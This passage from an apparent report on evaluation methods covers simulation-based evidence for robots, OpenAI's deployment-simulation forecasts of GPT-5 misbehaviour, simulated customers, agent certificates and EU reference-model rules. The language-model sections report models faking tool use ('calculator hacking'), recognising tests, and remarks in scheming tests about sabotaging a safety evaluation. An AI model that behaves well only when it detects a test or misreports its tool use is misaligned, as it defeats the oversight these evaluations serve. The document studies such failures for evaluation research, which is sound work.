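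| Correlation ρ | Worth of 100 real tests with 900 extra simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 179 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 369 | 526 |

A simulator's contribution depends on the square of the correlation, so a mediocre simulator adds very little, and running it more often hardly helps. At ρ = 0.3, the 900 simulations improve the estimate as much as nine real tests would.

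The ρ in this formula is the correlation across individual cases for a single policy. Robot studies usually report the correlation across the average scores of several policies instead. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for instance, defines its central measure this way. The two correlations can differ widely. In Hickok's 225 paired trials, the arm succeeded both in simulation and in reality 69 times, only in simulation 57 times, only in reality 10 times, and in neither 89 times. The correlation between the outcomes was about 0.46, although the ranking of the five policies was perfect. At that value, 100 real tests with 900 extra simulations are worth about 124 real tests. An applicant who cites a correlation of 0.98 across policies has not yet shown that simulation can replace many real tests.

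### Large gains for driving, almost none for walking

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to automated driving. Its simulator reconstructs recorded road scenes with neural networks and can generate views from positions the car never occupied. To estimate the average of the car's closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the study used 138 episodes with both real and simulated results and 781 with only simulated results. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and control variates lowered the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would have required 807 real episodes. With 781 extra simulations, even a perfect correlation would have lowered the variance by only 85%.

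The gains ranged from 69.5% to 81.7% on two measures, the distance on curved roads and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. These results are impressive, but the case was favourable. The simulator replayed scenes in which the same driving software had already driven, so the recorded positions of the other vehicles probably determined much of the outcome. Both measures are also continuous and vary in every episode, unlike crashes.

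Simulation barely improved the same team's estimate for a four-legged robot. The team measured how accurately the robot followed commands for speed and direction, using 200 paired tests and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they write that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But that comparison leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Compared with an estimate from all 200 real tests alone, the variance fell by only about 6%, equivalent to adding a dozen tests.

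A learned correction like this is more attractive when it is trained on data from elsewhere. In another experiment, run entirely in simulation, Luo and colleagues used a simple driving simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths, to predict the results of a more computationally demanding one, in which they react. Control variates alone reduced the variance by up to 22%, and the reduction reached 35% with a correction trained partly on other types of traffic scene.

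### Intervals that hold for small samples

Besides a good estimate, an assessor usually needs a range that contains the true success rate with a stated confidence, which is hard to calculate from a few dozen real tests. The company has to estimate the correlation, the variances and the best coefficient from the same few pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest assuming a bell curve or using Chebyshev's inequality, which is valid for any distribution but gives wide intervals. At 99% confidence, its interval extends 10 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 2.6 for the bell curve. Even Chebyshev's inequality requires the true variance, and an estimate from a small sample may be too low.

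Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this problem in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using artificial data with a known mean. They calculated control-variate intervals from 100 pairs. At the lower confidence levels, the intervals missed the true mean too often as the number of simulations grew. A company with real data would not notice this, because it doesn't know the true mean.

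Their own method, SureSim, is an application of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023 for combining a few reliable measurements with many predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a small sample of galaxies by eye, let a vision program classify the rest, and use the sample to correct the program's total. For robots, the simulator supplies the predictions:

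estimate = S_extra + (R − S_pair)

The term in brackets, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error on the paired cases. Rearranging the terms gives the control-variate formula with b = 1. The advance is the confidence interval, which is valid for any number of tests as long as every score lies between known limits such as 0 and 1.

SureSim constructs the interval by testing each possible value of the mean with a series of imaginary bets. If the value is correct, the bets are fair and a gambler is unlikely to win much. For a 90% interval, the method rejects a value if the observed results would have multiplied the gambler's stake at least tenfold. It rejects the true mean at most one time in ten. The remaining values form the interval.

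The team tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and created a 3D model of each from a photograph. For additional simulations they had more than 2,100 objects from a public collection. A single simulated attempt may fail by a few millimetres where the real one succeeds, so they simulated 20 slightly different positions for every real one and averaged the scores. The correlation was about 0.7 for a policy trained on one task and 0.59 for a more general policy called π0. With 60 paired tests, the method saved 20 to 25% of the real tests, which means that 60 did the work of about 75 to 80. (For the first policy, each of these tests was itself an average over five attempts with the same object.)

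The saving is modest partly because SureSim's guarantee limits how much the interval can narrow. For the first policy, the rectifier's variance was about half that of the real scores. An ordinary large-sample interval would have become about a quarter narrower, but SureSim's narrowed by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. The number of pairs also limits the saving. For π0, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations because the remaining uncertainty was about the simulator's error, and only more real tests could reduce that uncertainty.

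When the correlation is low, the rectifier varies more than the real results do, and the combined interval can be wider than the one from real tests alone. Calculating both intervals and reporting the narrower one raises the chance of missing the true value. A variant of SureSim avoids this by dividing the permitted error between the two. For a 90% interval, it computes the combined interval at 92.5% confidence and the real-only interval at 97.5%, then keeps the values that lie in both. A reviewer should expect the applicant to have chosen one of these procedures before the tests.

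### MetaFine's hybrid protocol

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built prediction-powered inference into MetaFine, a set of robot tests meant to make results from different laboratories comparable. The platform defines the range of object positions, draws a random sample and designates some of the sampled positions for real tests. The laboratory scans its workspace, and the platform converts the scan into a simulated scene. The laboratory tests every sampled position in simulation and the designated ones on its own robot, and the platform calculates the estimate and its interval. The laboratory can't favour easy real tests because it doesn't choose them. This safeguard would also be useful in certification, where the applicant has more to gain.

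The evidence that the protocol improves precision is limited. The authors tested two policies, π0.5 and π0, on one task, grasping an object shaped like the letter E. For each policy they ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 paired tests, and 300 further real trials as a reference. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of the reference trials. In the three small sets of real tests, its success rates were 75%, 55% and 75%, and the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%. The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three sets from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0.

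Improvements that large don't fit the paired results. The published counts imply a correlation between real and simulated outcomes of about 0.32 for π0.5 and 0.48 for π0. Even with the best coefficient, these correlations would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5% and 12% on average. A coefficient of 1, as in the authors' formula, would have slightly increased it. With only three sets, luck could explain the difference. The protocol may be sound, but it would take many more sets to show how much precision it adds.

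### What the guarantee requires

All these methods assume that the paired cases and the extra simulations are random samples from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose half of a delivery robot's journeys are in the rain, and its simulator overstates success by 5 points in dry weather and by 30 in the rain. The correct adjustment is 17.5 points. If the company runs all its real tests on dry days, the rectifier will be about 5, and the formula will give a precise answer that is more than 12 points too high. More simulations, in any weather, would not correct this error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often deliberately collect data in unusual or dangerous situations. If the company knows how much more often it sampled those situations, it can weight the cases to compensate, but weighting cannot account for conditions it never sampled.

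The extra simulations can cause the same problem. Badithela and colleagues took theirs from a different collection of objects because no large set existed with both real items and matching models. They removed items unlike anything in the real set, but in one experiment π0 still averaged 0.82 in the paired simulations and 0.77 in the additional ones. The formula assumes this gap arose because the real test cases were too easy, so it lowers the estimate by five points. That correction is wrong if the gap exists because the second collection is harder.

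The company also can't use the paired results to calibrate the simulator, because that would make the rectifier misleadingly small. For the same reason, Luo and colleagues leave any pairs they used to train a correction out of the estimate.

### Why a new policy needs its own pairs

The real results in the formula must come from the system that is up for approval. If a company reuses the error it measured in 100 paired tests of last year's policy and only simulates the new one, its estimate could be wrong. In Hickok's experiment, the simulator overstated the success rate of a policy called Galaxea 0.5 by 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from GR00T N1.7's simulated 56% would predict a real success rate of about 42%, but its real success rate was 24%.

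The correlation does not carry over reliably from one policy to another either. Hickok reports that simulated and real outcomes agreed in 56 to 91% of the layouts, depending on the policy. Together with the success counts, these percentages imply a correlation of 0.75 for MolmoAct2, the policy with the best agreement, and at most 0.2 for the policy with the worst. With 900 extra simulations, 100 real tests would provide as much information as about 202 real tests alone at the higher correlation, and no more than 104 at the lower one. Both correlations are uncertain because there were only 45 layouts, but a company that planned its tests around a correlation of 0.75 could end up with about half the evidence it expected.

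Policies differ in this way because they depend on different parts of the simulation. One that approaches objects slowly from above may never touch the inaccurate bin, while another knocks it over whenever the real bin is lighter than the simulated one. Training also matters. In *A Practical Recipe*, the average rank correlation for REALM rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the same policies received some additional training in that simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, extends the warning about validating on old designs to world models tuned on familiar versions of a policy. The Sim2Val driving results do not test this because every episode came from the same driving policy.

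Luo and colleagues point out that the formula also works with results from an earlier policy in place of simulations. The company would test the new policy on some of the cases the old one had faced, and use the old results on the remaining cases as the extra data. If the two policies succeed and fail on different cases, the correlation will be low and the estimate will hardly improve, but the old data won't introduce a systematic error.

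### Rare failures gain little

If a robot succeeds four times in five, 100 real tests contain enough failures to show whether the simulator predicts them. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, 100 tests have only a 1% chance of including any failure. Without a real failure, the company cannot estimate the correlation between simulated and real results. If the simulator also shows no failure on the paired cases but one among the 900 other simulated cases, prediction-powered inference puts the failure rate at about 1 in 900, a figure that comes entirely from the simulator.

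Even an excellent simulator would not make the estimate precise enough. At ρ = 0.9, the 100 tests give the precision of 369, but by the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Such a high correlation is also hard to achieve for rare events, because the simulator has to fail in the same cases as the real system and in almost no others. If a simulator fails in every case where the robot really fails, but also in nine harmless cases for each of those, its correlation with reality is only about 0.32. It could then reduce the number of real tests needed by at most 10%, however many simulations the company ran.

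SureSim's least successful experiment was a mild version of this. When the team left out the hardest starting position, π0's average real score rose to 0.983. The correlation with simulation was then −0.05, and the rectifier varied twice as much as the real scores, so simulation did not narrow the interval. The formulas also concern averages, as Luo and colleagues stress, and a robot with a good average can still have a rare but serious failure. The simulator with nine false alarms for each real failure would still help find such cases, because an engineer who tested only the cases it flagged would see the robot fail about one time in ten instead of one in 10,000.

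## Forecasting a language model's behaviour by simulating its use

A chatbot mostly reacts to text, so simulating its use doesn't require imitating gravity and friction, as simulating a robot does. Its developer also has records of millions of real conversations. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses such records to estimate how often the model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and test it on four releases from the GPT-5 series.

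In such a simulation, the new model writes replies to conversations that users had with an older model, so the results are still borrowed evidence. The transfer argument is that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and that the test setup works like the real product.

### From old conversations to a forecast

When OpenAI prepared to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, it drew a random sample of user messages from GPT-5.2's conversations. For each one, it kept the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and deleted the rest. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply.

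An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any that the audit finds. The team then finalises a grader for each item on the list. A grader is a set of instructions that another language model follows to decide whether a reply shows that behaviour. The forecast is the proportion of replies flagged using the grader. After the release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the proportion flagged with the forecast. The team has to finalise the graders beforehand, just as the shuttle company had to set its permissible error before its tests.

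In symbols, let r(X → Y) be the proportion of flagged replies when model X continues conversations from model Y's users, and r(X) the proportion in real use of X. The forecast for GPT-5.4 assumes that

r(5.4 → 5.2) ≈ r(5.4)

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The sample left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files and access through other companies' software. The study therefore validated the method for a narrower range of uses than OpenAI sells.

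### Better than hard prompts when rates change a lot

OpenAI's system cards report tests on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These hard prompts test a model on difficult cases, but they are a poor sample of ordinary use. The team compared predictions from the hard prompts with predictions from simulated use, across nine categories of harmful content and three changes of model. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

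Three of the hard prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change. Williams and colleagues also list the 14 smaller changes. The simulation was right on 8 of these and the hard prompts on 9, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

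### The old rates were as good a guide

An evaluator could also skip the simulation and assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. This is the simplest way to reuse an earlier model's results, and the simulation did not beat it. The simulation's forecast was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66).

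The score is a standard one for forecasts of rates. If the graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast was p, then

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. Common behaviours weigh heavily in the average. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 127, and this error cost the simulation more than a 21-fold error in a rarer behaviour.

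An earlier model's rates predict those of GPT-5.4 about as well as the simulation does, so the simulation's high correlation does not show that it adds anything. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of just under 0.9 and a median error of about 1.5-fold for both the simulation and the earlier rates. Even the earlier rates correlate highly because the real rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, and a behaviour that was common in one model is usually common in the next.

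Williams and colleagues reply that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours the old figures. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But an evaluator can't know before a release which rates will change, and can only look for categories where the forecast differs from the old rate by at least that factor. The published figures contain 8 such categories, and the simulation was closer in 4 of them.

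Part of the forecast error is a steady bias in some categories, which developers can measure in advance on the old model. GPT-5.2 harassed users in 56.0 of every 100,000 real replies but only 37.6 of every 100,000 simulated ones. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, so a bias measured on one model does not always hold for the next. People who evaluate robots don't have to assume that it holds, because they run paired real tests of the new system. A chatbot's developer can do that only by letting some people use the new model.

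For approval, it also matters when the forecasts were made. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. Later they corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The results above come from the revised forecasts, but only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release. Those beat the hard prompts in 7 of 9 categories, though the difference in average score was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

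### An unfaithful test environment

The 21-fold error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so an evaluator who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

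To find the cause of such errors, the team ran one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own users. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor measures how much the users' conversations changed, because only the conversations differ. The second measures how faithfully the test reproduces the product, because only the environment differs. The two factors can partly cancel each other out.

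The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The authors suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the product's, and they have since replaced that software. This is encouraging because developers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what users will do.

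An evaluator cannot run this check on a model that has no users yet, but can ask for it to be run on the old model, GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 behaves differently in the simulation than it did with real users, the environment is at fault. The check would still miss a fault in a tool that only the new model uses.

Conversations also change while a model is in service. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

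### Whether the model can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness", and it undermines borrowed evidence because good behaviour in an obvious test may not continue in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or tests. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, which ranged from mathematics problems to situations that tempt a model to cheat, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these were recognisable by their exam-style questions or by instructions to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or doing homework.

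The team also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before a reply, for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of a group of tests for scheming. Williams and colleagues report that nearly all the remarks in that group came from one of its 15 tests, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, and that eight of the others produced none.

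In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversations, and the older model's style might be noticeably different, so evaluators should repeat the measurement with two different models. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage anything, so a developer still needs artificial tests of how it would behave if it had that chance.

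### Imitating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and reconstructing every file and service as it was during the original conversation is often impossible. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response the computer would probably have given.

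The tool simulator draws on four sources. It can read the original session and repeat the responses that identical commands received, including temporary failures. It can actually run some commands in a copy of the program code from the time of that session. It can also look up responses to similar commands in other sessions, and it has read-only access to network services.

The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. A newer model, GPT-5.5, regenerated the last part of each session with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real and simulated endings side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

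This is not conclusive, because GPT-5.4 simulated the tools and was also the basis of the judge, and the two may share blind spots. Believable sessions could also contain too much or too little misbehaviour. A more direct check was to run GPT-5.4 again on its own sessions, and OpenAI reports that the resulting rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". The paper forecasts worse behaviour from GPT-5.5 in most categories, but gives no real rates to compare with the forecasts. The original session also helps less when a new agent solves the task differently, so the simulation may be least reliable for the agents that differ most from their predecessors.

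### Public conversations for outside assessors

OpenAI cannot give its users' private conversations to a regulator or an independent laboratory. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, is a possible substitute. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared how often they misbehaved with the models' real rates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An assessor could use this method to notice a large problem, but hardly to confirm that a rate is below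 a limit.

Outside assessors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In the same study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that may be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that the error grew most, about threefold, for concealed uncertainty. A grader who sees only a confident answer cannot tell whether the model's reasoning was equally confident.

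WildChat is a much weaker basis for forecasting how agents behave. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample have no more than two user messages, and few involve tools. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the rest. That ratio doesn't fit their average error of 3.6-fold for all misalignment categories, which include those six, so it seems safe to conclude only that errors are larger in the six.

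WildChat, a public collection of conversations, allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial tests of serious misconduct, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of these models were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mainly measure common faults such as made-up facts. GPT-5.4, which is an OpenAI model, may also rate OpenAI's models too highly, and nobody has compared WildChat forecasts for the other developers' models with their real rates.

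### Rare failures and new abilities

Replaying conversations can reveal only the failures that those conversations provoke. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failure rates of about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a model that sends a million replies a day would still fail five times a day.

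The search for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. The audit found no new kind in 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. A kind that occurred 2.9 times per 100,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Ruling out anything that common assumes that the audit detects whatever appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin, because the team could test the audit on only one new misbehaviour, calculator hacking. The audit would have detected it in GPT-5.1 before release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

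Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, while other researchers extrapolate from the most extreme outputs in a sample. Neither approach helps if a new model can do things its predecessor could not. People who talked to a model that could not access their email never asked it to delete messages, so their conversations cannot show whether its successor would delete the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. They add that the graders often rely on the chain of thought, so a model that reasons less openly could appear to improve.

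### Simulated customers

Deployment simulation regenerates a single reply, so nobody has to imitate the user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no real benefit from simulating more turns. But an agent that changes flight bookings has to be tested over a whole conversation, because its questions affect what the customer says next. Developers commonly have another language model play the customer.

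Two studies compared simulated customers with human ones on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In each task, the customer has written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and the agent must follow the company's rules while working with its database. A program counts the task as a success if the database ends up in the expected state, and in some tasks it also checks the information the agent gave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested 31 simulators against people in the United States. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in four countries.

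| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451 in the United States | About 40 in most groups, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail, three at each of six levels of difficulty |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (United States) |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50%, because of how the tasks were chosen |

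Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1% were three words or shorter, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to supply their details before the agent asked. Both studies also found that the result depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, success rates over all retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

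The two studies differ on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. The four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following the instructions. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the direction depended on the task. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

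Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times in simulation to sort the tasks by difficulty, and the simulated success rates seem to come from those same runs. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. Chance can't explain the drop from 60% to 39% in the same way, because the average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so chance errors would tend to make the 60% tasks look too hard. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large influence.

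The studies also treated people's mistakes differently. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the user alone for 62% and 40% of them respectively. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their role badly. This keeps poor role-playing from distorting the comparison, but it probably raises the success rate with people, and a company would still have to serve confused customers.

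Both teams measured the gap with a calibration error:

error = Σ w × |s − h|

For each group of similarly difficult tasks, s is the success rate with simulated customers, h is the rate with people, and w is the group's share of the total. Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 15.1 percentage points for Americans, although the average success rates differed by only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had an error of 9.6 points despite its unnatural politeness. Separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so much of GPT-4o's error may be ordinary variation. A simulator can apparently sound unnatural and still give roughly the right success rates, so an evaluator needs to check both.

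Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted the agent's success less accurately for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the first.

Changing the simulator's instructions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest gaps by telling simulated customers to be less polite. But when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, hesitate and show frustration, its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. An evaluator could use those paired results to correct the simulated success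 rate, as in the robot studies.

Even with a perfect imitation of the customer, the scoring would still be in doubt. People in Zhou and colleagues' study judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program had marked as failures, and judged a third of those it had marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

### Certificates based on a simulated pass rate

Some developers want to turn simulated results directly into a decision. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a Trust Certificate for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. Agents that pass at least 95% of their simulated scenarios get approval, those that pass between 80% and 95% need a human reviewer's consent, and the rest are rejected. Tuan founded the company whose platform would issue the certificates.

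Parts of the design are sensible. The certificate states what the agent may do and which rules apply to it, which amounts to a context of use. It is also digitally signed for one version of the code, the model and the formal description of the industry's rules, and becomes invalid when any of them changes. But the meaning of a 95% pass rate depends on the scenarios and on whether results in simulation match results in use.

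The pilot study mainly tested the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal had a language model write 1,800 of them using four methods and checked how many of 125 legal requirements they covered. Their own method, which starts from the formal description of the industry's rules, covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for a common method based on invented user types. An agent could still pass every scenario from their method without facing about half the requirements, and Tuan and Sanyal require 95% coverage for a certificate. They also planted 25 faults in agents. When the agents ran, scenarios from their method exposed 40% of the faults, the lowest share of the four methods, although these differences may be due to chance.

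The small number of scenarios also weakens the thresholds. Each set in the pilot contained 30, so an agent would need to pass at least 29 to reach 95%. An agent with a true pass rate of 90% would have about an 18% chance of doing so if the scenarios were independent. The thresholds are weaker still if the simulator overstates the agent's success rate. If it added 14 percentage points, as the simulated customers with the largest overstatement did in Zhou and colleagues' study, an agent that succeeded with 66% of people would reach the 80% needed for conditional approval.

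Tuan and Sanyal did not compare simulated pass rates with what agents did after deployment. Their closest evidence is an anecdote about a Vietnamese bank, where an agent on trial missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list before the simulation revealed that it was dropping the accents from Vietnamese names. They call the two thresholds "illustrative" and say that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in the pilot reached 95%. Deployment simulation has weaker results than its headline figures suggest, but OpenAI could discover this because it stated rates before release and measured them again afterwards. A regulator would need the same comparison for the certificate, over many agents, to know what failure rate a 95% pass implies.

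## Letting a new model rely on an earlier model's results

OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses old conversations, but the new model still answers them. Developers often skip a test of the new model altogether and cite the result of an earlier model, which serves as the reference model. The transfer argument, that the two models do not differ in any way that matters, is hardest to make for a new generation or a separately trained model, because the developer can't list what it changed.

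### The European conditions

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets conditions for relying on an earlier model's results. Independent experts drafted the Code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories. The developer decides whether its model meets the conditions but must justify the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

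The developer makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A model may therefore rely on an earlier one for weapons and still need a full assessment for manipulation.

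For an earlier model to qualify as a "safe reference model" for a given risk, the developer must have put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. Models that were on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, and about other models if they have all the information a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

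The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. After looking for risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
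3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased. Relevant differences include propensities (what a model tends to do), safeguards, and the tools and access it has.

The European Commission also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or unfamiliarity with the reference model, but gives no figure. The margin should count against the developer, so that even with the uncertainty added, the new model's score is at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. A developer might instead use the margin of error to justify a higher score, as long as the difference could be due to chance. Small tests have wide margins of error, so a model that fails under the first reading could easily pass under the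 second.

If a model qualifies for a risk, its developer need not have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access to it afterwards. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that companies otherwise send the AI Office on their most capable models.

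The Code does not name the developer's own evaluations among the exemptions, although it mentions parts of the full assessment that a developer may have "reduced". *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might use this. Its hypothetical developer runs lighter evaluations to confirm that a model stays within established limits. The developer still fully assesses any risk for which the model is not similar to the earlier one, and keeps watching for unexpected capabilities. METR notes that its example may not fully comply with the Code.

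These exemptions remove some of the people best placed to notice a bad comparison. An outside evaluator might find that the new model is stronger than its developer believed, but a developer that believes its model is similar to an earlier one no longer has to appoint an evaluator. The AI Office can check the developer's written justification, but the public may never see it.

Many more models could eventually use the exemptions. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the Act presumes that a model is covered once its training exceeds a certain amount of computation, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the frontier, and Appendix 2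 would spare them much of the work.

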